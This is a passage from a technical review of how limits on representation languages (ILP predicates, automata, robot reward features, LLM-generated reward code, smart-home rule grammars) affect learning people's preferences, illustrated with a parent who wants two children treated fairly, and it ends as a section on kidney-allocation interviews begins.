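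Disco searches only the predicates the user allows in hypotheses, so it can't restore a deleted declaration for Ben.

### When an invented predicate adds something

Some ILP systems can extend their own vocabulary, which is called predicate invention. Suppose a system has to learn "grandparent" from examples, and its facts mention only mothers and fathers. It can write four rules, one for each combination of mother and father. Alternatively, it can invent a predicate, `inv`, which a person would read as "parent", and define it with two short rules, one linking mothers to their children and one linking fathers to theirs. A third rule then covers all four combinations: A is a grandparent of B if `inv` links A to someone whom `inv` links to B. This reduces the program from 12 atomic statements to 7. In *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, Cropper and Morel (2021) call an invention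 useful if it leads to a better solution, which in their paper means a shorter one, and necessary if the hypothesis space contains no solution without it.

One way to tell the two apart is to replace the invented name with its definition wherever it appears. If the language allows the resulting rules, the invention only shortened them, as routines do in library learning. If not, the invention let the language express something new.

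For example, suppose the parent wants Ana and Ben to do the same activity for the same number of hours, and the language allows only two conditions per rule. Comparing the activities takes two conditions and comparing the hours takes two more, so no permitted rule can require both. With invention, the system can write three permitted rules:

```
inv1(D) ← ana_does(D,X), ben_does(D,X)
inv2(D) ← ana_hours(D,H), ben_hours(D,H)
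acceptable(D) ← inv1(D), inv2(D)
```

Replacing the two invented names with their definitions gives a single rule with four conditions, which the language forbids. If the language allowed four conditions, the invented names would be unnecessary.

The grandparent example also depends on the limit. Cropper and Morel ran their experiments with at most three rules per program. Under that limit, a learner cannot produce the four-rule version and has to invent "parent".

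Predicate invention is difficult because the system has to decide when to invent a predicate, how many arguments to give it and whether to keep it. Users of older systems had to supply this information or suitable metarules. Cropper and Morel's system, Poppi, works out the number and type of arguments itself. In their experiments, invention greatly improved learning when it was useful and didn't impair it too much when it was unnecessary.

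Poppi defines every invented predicate in terms of existing ones, so invention can't make up for missing facts about Ben.

### Who chose the vocabulary for learned norms

Researchers have used ILP to learn norms from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that helps a designer repair the rules of a virtual institution. In its case study, members of a file-sharing community, except for a few VIPs, must share a block of a file before they download another. The designer writes an initial set of rules, then supplies a sequence of events and says which of them should count as violations. If the rules classify the events differently, the system suggests changes to the rules.

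One of the initial rules used the wrong variable, and another omitted the exception for VIPs. The system first suggested adding "not a VIP" to the second rule and deleting a condition from the first. This change fitted the designer's example but produced unwanted violations at every step, because the designer had ruled out only a few specific ones. After the designer stated that no other violations should occur, the system took 23 seconds to produce a revision that corrected the variable, kept the exception and added a missing rule about misuse.

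The system could learn the exception because `isVIP` was already in the designer's facts. By default, the language consists of the events and properties that the designer has declared. Corapi and colleagues say that the designer is ultimately responsible for choosing the mode declarations, and that too few may lead to partial solutions. They also prove that the revisions converge on the intended rules if the set of examples is complete and the language can express those rules. If `isVIP` had been missing, the designer would have had to notice that some members deserved an exception and declare that property.

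In *GenEth* (2014), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson give this role to an ethicist. The ethicist enters cases in which someone must choose between two actions, rates how far each action satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm, and says which action is better. An ILP learner then looks for a general principle based on the differences between the two actions' ratings. The ethicist can add new duties when new cases require them.

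Such a principle can't express the parent's preference if the only duties are "benefit Ana" and "benefit Ben". Choosing "both go" over "only Ana goes" adds one unit of benefit for Ben and changes nothing for Ana. Choosing "only Ben goes" over "neither goes" has the same effect, but the parent wants the first choice and rejects the second. The ethicist would have to add a duty to treat the children alike, and would see the need for it from the second choice, where equal treatment means giving Ben less.

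### Counting turns with a finite machine

Grammar induction is the task of learning a set of strings from examples. It suits preferences about sequences of events because a string can record the order in which the events happened.

Suppose either Ana or Ben chooses the film each week. A record of their turns uses A for Ana and B for Ben, so ABBA covers four weeks. The parent accepts a record if Ana and Ben have the same number of turns.

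A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one letter at a time, and the current state and letter determine the next state. It accepts the string if it ends in one of its accepting states. Regular languages are the sets of strings that such machines can recognise, and the parent's set isn't one of them.

To see why, suppose a machine with *n* states accepts exactly the records with equal turns. Consider *n* + 1 records: the empty one, A, AA, and so on up to *n* As. There are more records than states, so two of them must lead to the same state. Say these two contain *i* and *j* As, where *i* is smaller than *j*. If *i* Bs are added to both, the first record is balanced and the second has more As than Bs. But the machine reads the same Bs starting from the same state, so it ends in the same state both times. It must therefore accept both records or reject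 both, and either result is wrong for one of them. This holds for every *n*, so adding states never solves the problem completely.

A finite machine can still be right most of the time. One such machine has 2*k* + 2 states: one for each lead from −*k* to *k*, and one that permanently rejects the record once either child gets further ahead. It is correct as long as the lead stays within *k*, but it wrongly rejects a record in which Ana gets *k* + 1 turns in a row and then Ben gets *k* + 1.

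There are 184,756 balanced records of 20 weeks. The share that the machine wrongly rejects falls quickly as *k* grows:

| Largest lead it can track | States | Balanced 20-week records wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99% |
| 3 | 8 | 42% |
| 5 | 12 | 5% |
| 10 | 22 | None |

These figures give every order of turns equal weight. If the children nearly always alternate, a machine with four states might go years without a mistake, and the parent would have no reason to suspect that it can't count. The machine with 22 states makes no mistakes on records of up to 20 weeks, because neither child can get more than ten turns ahead and still finish even in that time.

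A context-free grammar, which can nest patterns inside one another, expresses the preference for records of any length with three rules. A balanced record can be empty or have the form A S B S or B S A S, where each S is any balanced record. Another parent might care only that neither child is ever more than three turns ahead. A finite machine with eight states can express that preference exactly.

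### Learning from approved examples alone

Allowing leads of different sizes makes it harder to learn which limit the parent has in mind. *L*₁ is the set of records in which neither child is ever more than one turn ahead, *L*₂ is the set for two turns, and so on. Each set contains the one before it. A further hypothesis, *L*∞, is that the parent accepts any record. A finite machine can recognise each of these sets.

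In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that sees only strings from the right set, in any order, with every string appearing at least once. The learner guesses the set after each string, and it succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on. Gold's theorem implies that no learner can succeed for every hypothesis in a collection like this one.

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a proof that builds a misleading sequence of records. The learner sees records from *L*₁ until it settles on *L*₁, then records from *L*₂ until it settles on *L*₂, and so on. If it fails to settle on some *L*ₙ, it fails for a parent whose limit is *n*. If it always settles, it changes its guess infinitely often. But we can arrange for every possible record to appear eventually, so the sequence is also valid for a parent who accepts anything, and the learner never settles on that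 answer.

Approved examples can't correct a guess that is too generous. If the parent's real limit is five turns but the learner infers from 100 records that anything is acceptable, every later approved record will still fit that guess, and only a disapproved record could show the mistake.

Johnson points out several common misreadings of the theorem. Whether a collection of languages can be learned depends on how the languages overlap, not on whether any one of them is too complicated. Any single language is trivially learnable, because a learner that always guesses it succeeds. An infinite collection is also easy to learn if no two of its languages share a string. One critic objected that children don't test every possible grammar as Gold's learners do, but Johnson replies that the theorem covers every learner, including those with limited memory or a preference for some hypotheses.

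A designer can therefore make the problem solvable by removing one hypothesis, *L*∞. The learner can then guess that the limit is the largest lead it has seen so far, and it will eventually be right. Capping the possible limits would also work. If the only hypotheses are limits of one, two or three turns and "anything goes", the learner can guess the smallest set that fits. But then it can't express the preference of a parent whose limit is four, and once it sees a lead of four, it will decide that this parent accepts anything.

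### Labels, questions and probabilities

The learner can avoid Gold's result without excluding any of these hypotheses if the parent labels every record as acceptable or not. It can then go through a list of hypotheses and guess the first one that fits all the labels. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* notes that Gold showed that this kind of information is strictly more powerful than approved examples alone.

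Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can efficiently identify any finite automaton if it can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the target automaton accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton and asks whether it accepts exactly the same strings as the target. If it doesn't, the teacher supplies a string on which the two differ. The number of queries that Angluin's algorithm, L*, needs grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of these counterexamples.

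Equivalence queries are hard for a parent to answer, because the parent would have to look at a diagram of states and arrows and find a record it misclassifies. L* also works only if a finite automaton can express the parent's rule. If the parent wants equal turns over any length of time, every automaton L* proposes is wrong, and each correction only makes the next one larger.

Assumptions about probability offer another way around Gold's theorem. In a 1969 thesis, James Horning showed that a learner can identify a probabilistic context-free grammar from positive examples if they are sampled randomly from it, because the absence of some strings is then evidence about the grammar.

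Suppose the parent reports only approved four-week records, and the learner assumes that each is chosen at random from all the records the parent would accept. Of the 16 possible records, 6 are balanced. A balanced record therefore has a probability of 1/6 if the parent requires equal turns and 1/16 if the parent accepts any record, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of equal turns by 16/6. If the first ten records are all balanced, those odds grow by a factor of about 18,000.

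That conclusion depends on how the records were produced. If the children alternate out of habit, all ten records would be balanced even if the parent would accept anything. The learner would then be nearly certain of a rule the parent doesn't hold, even though its language contained the right one.

### Choosing the grammar class from the data

A probabilistic learner can consider both finite machines and richer grammars, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them in advance. The learner can give shorter grammars a higher prior probability and use the data to choose between the two classes.

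In *The Learnability of Abstract Syntactic Principles* (2011), Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier tried this on speech addressed to a child. They replaced each word with its grammatical category, which left 2,336 distinct sentence patterns. They then compared several kinds of grammar on samples ranging from a few very common patterns to all of them. On the smallest samples, the best-scoring grammars had no nested phrases. On the full set, a context-free grammar scored best. It fit the data somewhat less well than a full list of the patterns or a closely fitted regular grammar, but it was shorter than either, and this outweighed the worse fit.

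The learner therefore moved to a richer language only when it had enough data to justify the change. In the parent example, a similar learner might start with a small machine that tracks a lead of one or two turns, then switch to general counting after seeing larger leads even out. The learner could switch only because both kinds of grammar were in its hypothesis space from the start. Perfors and colleagues also wrote many of the candidate grammars by hand, so their result is mostly about choosing between good grammars, which is easier than finding them.

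Yang and Piantadosi, in *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2022), had their learner search for the grammars as well. It builds programs from a small set of basic operations and can in principle express any computation. They tested it on 74 formal languages, using only positive examples. From small amounts of data, it found the right pattern for almost all of them, including several languages that no finite automaton can recognise. In one of these, every string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, so recognising it takes the same kind of counting as the parent's equal turns.

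These results are good evidence against choosing a very restrictive grammar out of fear that a richer one would need too much data. Their relevance to values is less certain, partly because the strings in the second study came from short formal rules, which suits a learner biased toward short programs. Both studies also began with strings of clearly defined symbols, whereas the parent's system must first decide whether a week counts as Ben's turn if he chose the film but everyone watched something else.

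### Learning automata from preferences

Researchers have also used automata to describe what a robot should do. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023), Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues combine membership queries with comparisons between two behaviours. They cite evidence that people answer comparisons more accurately than membership queries, although each answer is less informative. They relate comparisons to membership by assuming that the person never prefers an unacceptable behaviour to an acceptable one. If the parent prefers ABAB to AAAB, for example, the learner can discard every automaton that accepts AAAB and rejects ABAB.

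In one experiment, a robot on a grid must avoid lava and reach a charging tile, and if it gets wet, it must visit a drying tile before it charges. The robot already knows about the lava and the charging tile and has to learn the drying rule. L* needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries. Shah and colleagues' method could use fewer than 11 membership queries by asking more comparisons instead. Each time they doubled the penalty for a membership query, the method replaced some of these queries with comparisons, using about two on average for each query it avoided. A program answered all the questions in these tests, so the results show how many questions the method needs, not how well people would answer them.

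This method is guaranteed to find the right specification only if that specification is in the hypothesis space. When answers conflict, the method can identify a set of them that the user could correct or drop. This helps if the user has made a mistake. But if a designer has capped the number of states, there may be no automaton that fits all the answers even when they are correct, and dropping some of them would hide the fact that the automaton is too small.

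Someone first has to decide which events become letters. For the robot, the letters are the colours of the tiles. For a reward machine, which gives rewards that depend on a finite memory of past events, a labelling function turns raw states into events such as "Ben chose the film". In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) remark that writing a reward machine and its labelling function by hand can be daunting. An earlier paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), shows how to learn the machine from optimal behaviour without seeing its rewards or internal states. The 2026 method works without labels as well. It uses only raw states and information about how the agent acts, and it can request longer recordings when the existing ones aren't enough to determine the answer.

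They demonstrate this on small grid worlds, where the raw state contains everything the task depends on. In the parent's home, such a learner could work out that Ben's turns matter without anyone defining "turn", but only if its sensors record who chose the film.

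## Experiments on learning people's objectives with an incomplete vocabulary

A robot arm's sensors usually record far more than its reward function uses. The designer picks a few features, such as a cup's distance from the table, and the robot learns how much each one matters to a person. In the early experiments on incomplete vocabularies, researchers left out a feature on purpose, asked people to correct the robot about it, and recorded what the robot learned instead.

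### A push the robot can't explain

The robot in Dragan's example, which a woman pushes away to keep it at a distance, is carrying a cup. It has a feature for the cup's distance from the table but none for distance from her. Her push also happens to lower the cup a little, so the robot concludes that she wants it nearer the table. The usual learning rule makes this mistake almost unavoidable:

new weights = old weights − α · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

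Here Φ is the total of each feature along a path, the weights set the penalty on each feature, and α sets the size of the change. If a push alters any known feature, the rule changes that feature's weight, whatever the person meant.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extend this work with a test for missing features. They use the exponential choice rule from earlier, with cost in place of utility:

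P(action | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · *C*_θ(action))

*C*_θ is the cost of the action under the weights θ. Most learners fix β in advance, but this one estimates β together with θ. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the person's behavior looks close to random under every hypothesis, and the hypothesis space is probably missing something. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. For this to work, the weight vector must have a fixed magnitude, because doubling all the weights and halving β gives the same predictions.

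The test detects the grammar gap in the parent's case. Whatever separate weights the learner tries for Ana and Ben, two of the parent's four answers are evidence for a high β and the other two are equally strong evidence against it, so the most probable β is zero. The learner would therefore report that it can't explain the answers, rather than conclude that the parent has no preference.

Checking every θ takes too long while the arm is moving, so the robot uses a shortcut. It compares the push *u* with *u*\*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

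β̂ = *k* / (2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²))

where *k* is the number of dimensions of a push and λ is how much the person dislikes effort. Suppose the only known feature is height, and someone pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 4 sideways. Three units straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so the difference is 25 − 9 = 16. With only 1 unit sideways, the difference is 10 − 9 = 1, and β̂ is 16 times higher. A largely sideways push is a poor way to lower a cup, which suggests that the person wanted something else. The robot then scales its weight change by the probability that the push was about a known feature.

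To calibrate that probability, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the arm once each to change the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from them. They calculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list. It was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

A user study with 12 participants tested the full method. The robot arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and it had the relevant feature in only half the tasks. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended significantly closer to the desired movement than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what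 they wanted. This is to be expected, since ignoring a push prevents unintended learning without teaching the robot what the person wants.

### When clumsiness looks like a missing feature

A low β can have other causes, which is the weak point of this test. Bobu and colleagues looked for such cases by asking 12 people to guide the arm from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

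| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective, with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | "Avoid the laptop", with high confidence, from some demonstrations |
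| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

In the third case, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. A wrong hypothesis explained these paths well, so the test failed to detect the gap in the robot's vocabulary. Other participants took a path that did not avoid the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. With all 12 combined, confidence was lower than in the first case, though "avoid the laptop" still ranked slightly above the other hypotheses.

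The fourth case shows the opposite error. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal path lowered the cup to the table immediately and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like noise. Arguably the robot didn't quite have the right feature here either, because its definition of "close to the table" differed from theirs.

A parent who tosses a coin for each answer could also cause a false alarm, because on average they would give the same low β as the consistent parent whose rule the language can't express. The choice rule treats each answer as a separate event, so it doesn't use the fact that one parent keeps giving the same answers. Repeating the questions would help, since a parent tossing coins has a 1 in 65,536 chance of giving the same answers in all five rounds of the four comparisons. But repetition wouldn't have helped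 with the table, where most people departed from the robot's ideal path in the same way.

The robot's response to an alarm therefore matters a lot. Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some settings it could dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on. That seems reasonable for an accidental bump, but the robot would also dismiss a correction from the woman who wants the arm further from her body. Asking her takes little effort when she is standing next to the robot.

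### Teaching the missing feature

If the robot does ask, the person needs a way to teach the new feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose feature traces in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person places the robot's arm above it and then moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature should be strongest at the start of the trace and weaken steadily.

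A single trace yields many comparisons because every earlier state should score at least as high as every later one. A trace with 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 741. Ten such traces give 7,410, plus another 90 that train the learner to treat all the starting points as equal and all the end points as equal. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the original push to work out the feature's weight.

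Bobu and colleagues compared this method, called FERL, with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and had to learn a third. FERL received up to ten traces. The network received the two known features and up to ten demonstrations, which were longer than the traces and so contained more states. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data and improved with more traces, while the network showed no such trend. The network had to learn both what matters and how much it matters from demonstrations, which contain little information about states that a good path avoids. They acknowledge that the network might match FERL if given more demonstrations.

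In a second study, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on these features also performed better than the neural network, even though the network had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* leaves open whether people can identify which feature to teach, because the researchers told participants which one to teach. The paper also notes that people may not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort.

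*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations from the start. The person first teaches each feature separately with traces, then teaches the combined reward.

A parent could use a trace to teach the learner a feature for unequal treatment. The trace would start with all 20 of the year's tickets going to Ana and move one at a time to Ben until each child has ten. Those 11 situations give 55 comparisons, and with the feature learned from them, a weighted sum can express a preference for equal shares. This would still require the raw data to include Ben's tickets.

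PRESCA, which learns concepts such as "in the storage area" from labelled images, requires more knowledge from the user. The user names the missing concept and links it causally to one that the system already has. In the Minecraft example, the agent has to be in the storage area to pick up the broken ladder. PRESCA lets the agent wander until "has the broken ladder" becomes true, and treats the state just before that as a likely example of being in the storage area. It finds other likely examples by taking short random walks from there. It picks random states as negative examples, on the assumption that most concepts are rarely true. The user labels the states whose classification is uncertain.

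Soni and colleagues report that this took 303 labels when the known concept was one causal step away. When it was two or three steps away, PRESCA also had to learn the concepts in between and needed 381 and 382 labels in total, respectively. The user also had to draw boxes around the relevant part of 15 and 30 images, without which the tasks took 527 and 689 labels. In every case, the trained agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps without entering the storage area, whereas an agent trained without the preference always entered it.

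A few hundred labels is a lot of work for one preference, but later users can reuse the concept. The bigger limitation is that a program simulated the user and answered every question correctly. It had been given the missing concept, its name and what it caused. Real users would have to work these out without help from PRESCA, and the experiments did not test whether they can.

### Letting a language model write the features

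More recent systems use a language model for some of this work. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write reward functions as Python code. The system receives successful demonstrations and unsuccessful attempts, but no description of the task. The language model writes a set of candidate functions that should give successful states higher scores than the others. GRACE keeps the best candidates, shows the model the states they scored wrongly, and has it revise the code, repeating this for many rounds.

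They tested it on BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms where an agent has to find objects and open doors. They compared it with GAIL, which trains a neural network to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's own attempts and uses the result as a reward. The table gives the share of attempts in which the trained agent succeeded:

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations per task | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations per task |
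|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

GRACE used eight demonstrations and GAIL used 2,000, but the two methods had different inputs. GRACE's code read a grid that listed the type, colour and condition of every object, while GAIL's network received images and had to learn to recognise objects such as doors. Much of the difference may therefore have come from the grid, which already contained the vocabulary the tasks needed.

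The comparison was closer on simulated walking robots. In all four tasks, GRACE's rewards led to better movement than a network trained on 10 demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, the network scored higher on the humanoid, the most complicated robot, with 6,521 against 5,921 for the better version of GRACE. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble reading the long lists of numbers describing the humanoid's state. GRACE also needed about 2,000 language model calls for each task, so it partly replaces data with computation. The experiments used GPT-4o and a small open model, and current models would probably do better.

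GRACE's code separated successful from unsuccessful states perfectly on all the BabyAI tasks, yet on the matching-door task, agents trained on it succeeded less than half as often as agents trained on the true reward. The code may have given too little guidance on the way to the door, which was the problem in an early version of the two-door task. It may also have missed something that the examples didn't test, and the success rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

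In their July 2026 survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that a generated reward program can compute its formula precisely and still reward the wrong behaviour if the available variables leave out something important. GRACE's experiments on Android phones show how this could happen. The language model received both the screen image and a structured list of the elements on it, but the reward function could read only the list, so it could not have expressed a preference about something visible only in the image.

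Real robots often have no ready-made list of variables. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, build one from video. Their system, FLORA, tracks points on the gripper, the object it handles and the target, and a language model writes a reward program over the movements of those points. Five demonstrations are enough for tasks such as inserting a peg or opening a box, and the same reward still works when the camera angle or the object changes. They report that SARM, a neural reward model, needs over 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks like folding a T-shirt. Folding cloth is harder than inserting a peg, so these figures don't show how much of the difference in data comes from the representation language.

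FLORA's vocabulary depends on which regions it tracks. Either a person marks these regions once for each type of task, or an object detector marks them. If neither marks the person standing next to the robot, FLORA's vocabulary has the same gap as the robot arm's did in 2018.

### Learning weights for generated features

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, return to weighted sums, but with features written by a language model. In their system, EARS, one model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. The two models discuss what people might care about in a task, drop whatever the available data can't measure, and write the rest as Python functions. EARS then invents pairs of outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long lockdown and more under a short one, asks which is better, and uses the answers to fit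 a weight to each feature.

The experiments tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. Each learned reward was scored by how well its ranking of 500 outcomes agreed with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. After 2,000 noisy comparisons, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on two insulin objectives. When it used the raw observations as features, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07, because the observations included many irrelevant measurements and EARS used its questions on them. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is one of the clearer demonstrations that a small, well-chosen vocabulary reduces the data needed.

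EARS also needed far fewer comparisons than a neural reward model trained on real outcomes. That network received every observation from every step, which for the insulin task comes to more than half a million numbers per outcome. A second network, which received only the total of each observation, did much better than the first, and EARS generally matched or beat it. So part of the first network's disadvantage came from the form of its input.

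In these tests, a program answered the questions in place of people. It had to judge invented outcomes described only by the generated features, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted its preferences to those features, using the same 500 outcomes on which they later scored EARS. This probably made the task easier than it would be with a real person, who might care about something the features leave out and could not express that by answering these questions.

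In another version, a language model read a written description of the objective and answered the comparisons. On one pandemic objective, EARS scored 0.32 with the language model's answers, even when the description was very detailed, compared with 0.73 when the program answered. The feature-writing process was the same in both versions, so the language model's answers probably caused most of the drop.

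If EARS had only separate features for Ana's and Ben's outings, it could not represent the parent's preference. One version of EARS assumes error-free answers and looks for weights that satisfy all of them. It would find no solution for the parent's four comparisons, which is a clear sign that the language is too small. The version that allows for noise would set both weights to zero. Either version would work if the language model wrote a feature for the difference between the children's outings.

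### Examples needed and preferences lost

These experiments used different tasks and different kinds of evidence, so the numbers below can't be used to rank the methods. The experiments show what people have to provide for each kind of language and what that language still leaves out.

| Language | Evidence used | Preferences it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features with weights | A single push can change a weight; 12 demonstrations settled the unclear case | Anything without a feature, and combinations that a weighted sum can't express |
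| Features that people can add | 10 traces per feature in FERL; 303 to 382 labels per concept in PRESCA | Those whose missing feature nobody notices or can teach |
| Generated features with weights | 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons in EARS | Those the language model doesn't think of or the data can't measure |
| Generated code | 8 demonstrations per task in GRACE on BabyAI; 5 in FLORA | Anything that its variables omit |
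| Neural network | 10 demonstrations were too few on the arm; 2,000 per task for GAIL; over 200 hours for SARM | Anything missing from its inputs, and patterns that its training data doesn't reveal |

Comparisons within a single study are the most reliable, and they mostly favour the smaller language when data is scarce. But the researchers knew the true objective in advance and usually chose inputs that could express it, so these experiments measure the benefit of a good vocabulary much better than the harm from a bad one.

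### Whether a neural network avoids the problem

A neural network can combine its inputs in ways nobody planned, so it closes most grammar gaps. It still has limits, but they are harder to find than a feature missing from a list.

First, someone had chosen the inputs, even for the robot arm. Its raw state contained 27 numbers for the positions of joints and objects, plus the orientation of the hand. The networks that learned features in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* picked up accidental correlations when they received both positions and orientations, so the researchers decided which of the two was relevant to each feature and gave the networks only that.

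A network's architecture can also limit which preferences it can represent. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that has to pick up several objects in turn. The first and second picks can look almost identical, so a network without memory may give them the same score even though the robot has made more progress by the second. Similarly, a network whose input covers only Sunday can't represent a parent's preference that Ben's Sunday match Ana's Saturday. Making the network larger doesn't help unless it also receives the history.

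Training data imposes another limit, because a network can learn patterns that hold only in the examples. Xu and colleagues report that neural reward models often misjudge scenes that look different but mean the same thing. Many models also learn from successful demonstrations on the assumption that later moments are closer to the goal. Zhang and colleagues point out that real tasks include waiting, searching and careful alignment, which these models would count as steady progress.

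Finally, most networks that learn from comparisons give each option a single score and assume that people choose by the exponential rule. If a family votes for A over B, B over C, and C over A, no network of any size can represent those votes with such scores. Zhang and colleagues mention this dependence on one consistent score, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the choice rule can also be limiting.

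A neural network reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and it makes the remaining gaps harder to detect. In the paper on misspecification, Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive hypothesis space can explain almost any single input. The robot then needs much more evidence to find that none of its hypotheses fit.

This effect can be large in the parent's example. Suppose the system records nine yes/no predicates about each day but nothing about Ben, who is out on half the days at random. The parent labels 20 days by the both-or-neither rule. Without information about Ben, the labels look like coin tosses. The chance that any conjunction of the nine predicates fits all 20 is below 2%, so a learner limited to conjunctions will almost certainly fail to fit them, which reveals that something is wrong. A learner that can express every rule fits all 20 whenever no two days have the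 same record, which happens about 69% of the time if all 512 possible records are equally likely.

Testing the second learner on new days would then show that it predicts no better than chance. But it would do almost as badly if the system did record Ben, because 20 labels cover only a tiny share of the possible records. Poor predictions could therefore mean a careless parent, a missing input or too few examples. If the parent kept judging two days with identical records differently, that would still suggest a missing input, but such pairs become rarer as the records become more detailed.

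## Surveys and interviews: how much of what people want fits a given language

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance what the person would want. A survey or interview starts with what people say they want, and researchers can then check how much of it can be expressed in a given language.

### Wishes for a smart home

Smart-home rules are a convenient test because the language for writing them is small and ordinary people use it. In trigger-action programming, every rule has the form "if this happens, then do that". In 2014 the best-known trigger-action service, IFTTT, allowed one trigger and one action per rule.

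That year Blase Ur, Michael Littman and colleagues asked 318 people what they would want a smart home to do and collected 1,590 wishes. Examples in a Brown University summary (2014) range from starting the coffee pot from the bedroom to shooting lasers at intruders. Ur and colleagues judged that 62.6% of the wishes required programming. All of these could be written as trigger-action rules if a rule could have several triggers and several actions, but 22% of them could not if a rule could have only one of each.

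A small extension of the grammar therefore closed the whole gap without making the language noticeably harder to use. In a follow-up test, people used both the simple and the extended version fairly well, and those with no programming experience did as well as the rest. The parent's wish needs the extended version, where it can be written as two rules: "if Ana has an outing and Ben doesn't, tell me", and the same rule with the names swapped.

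This result concerns only the grammar, not the vocabulary, because the researchers who classified the wishes could add sensors that didn't exist. "If an intruder enters, fire the lasers" is a well-formed rule, but the house still needs a sensor that can distinguish an intruder from a visiting relative. Letting researchers invent sensors can also hide a gap in the grammar. For example, the parent's wish needs only one trigger if someone assumes a sensor that detects unequal treatment.

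In *Understanding User Needs in Smart Homes and How to Fulfil Them* (2023), Mattioli and Paternò had people write the rules themselves. Their 34 participants, students in their twenties with some training in web programming, spent a week listing automations for their own homes. They described each one in ordinary language, then filled in a template, where they could imagine any device and invent new operators. Of the 204 automations, 50 went beyond a standard rule, even though a standard rule could include several triggers, conditions and actions.

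| What the automation needed | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit time check in the trigger | 19 | The windows have stayed shut for 24 hours |
| Timing that the wording only implied | 10 | The fridge "remains" open |
| Delayed or repeated actions | 8 | Send a text, wait five minutes, then call |
| A further check after an action | 7 | Turn up the heating, then check the humidity |
| Programming constructs such as counters | 6 | Release pet food at most three times a day |
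| Groups of things | 3 | All the children's devices |

The numbers add up to slightly more than 50, so some automations presumably needed more than one addition.

The two studies define a fitting rule differently, which may explain part of the difference between full coverage and three quarters. The level of detail probably matters too, because a one-line wish in a survey can leave out conditions that are hard to express as a simple rule. "Turn off the stove when I leave the kitchen" fits a simple rule, but one participant wanted this only when they had forgotten the stove. Mattioli and Paternò interpret the wish as implying a period in which the stove is on and unattended. A 20-minute timer would come close, but it would also turn off the stove when someone had left a stew to simmer on purpose.

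Coverage also looks worse when counted by participant than by automation. Participants wrote six automations each on average. If the automations that the language can't express were spread randomly among participants, fewer than one in five people who wrote six would be able to express all of them.

Even a language that could express all of these rules wouldn't necessarily capture people's values. Participants recorded the purpose of each automation, such as comfort or saving energy, in a separate field that the rule didn't use. If a comfort rule turns the heating up and an energy rule turns it down, neither rule specifies which purpose matters more.

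### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Moral choices are harder to capture in a given language because people have to weigh one consideration against another. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney when there aren't enough. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count, then explained three choices, each between two patients. Each patient's profile listed the years of life they would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

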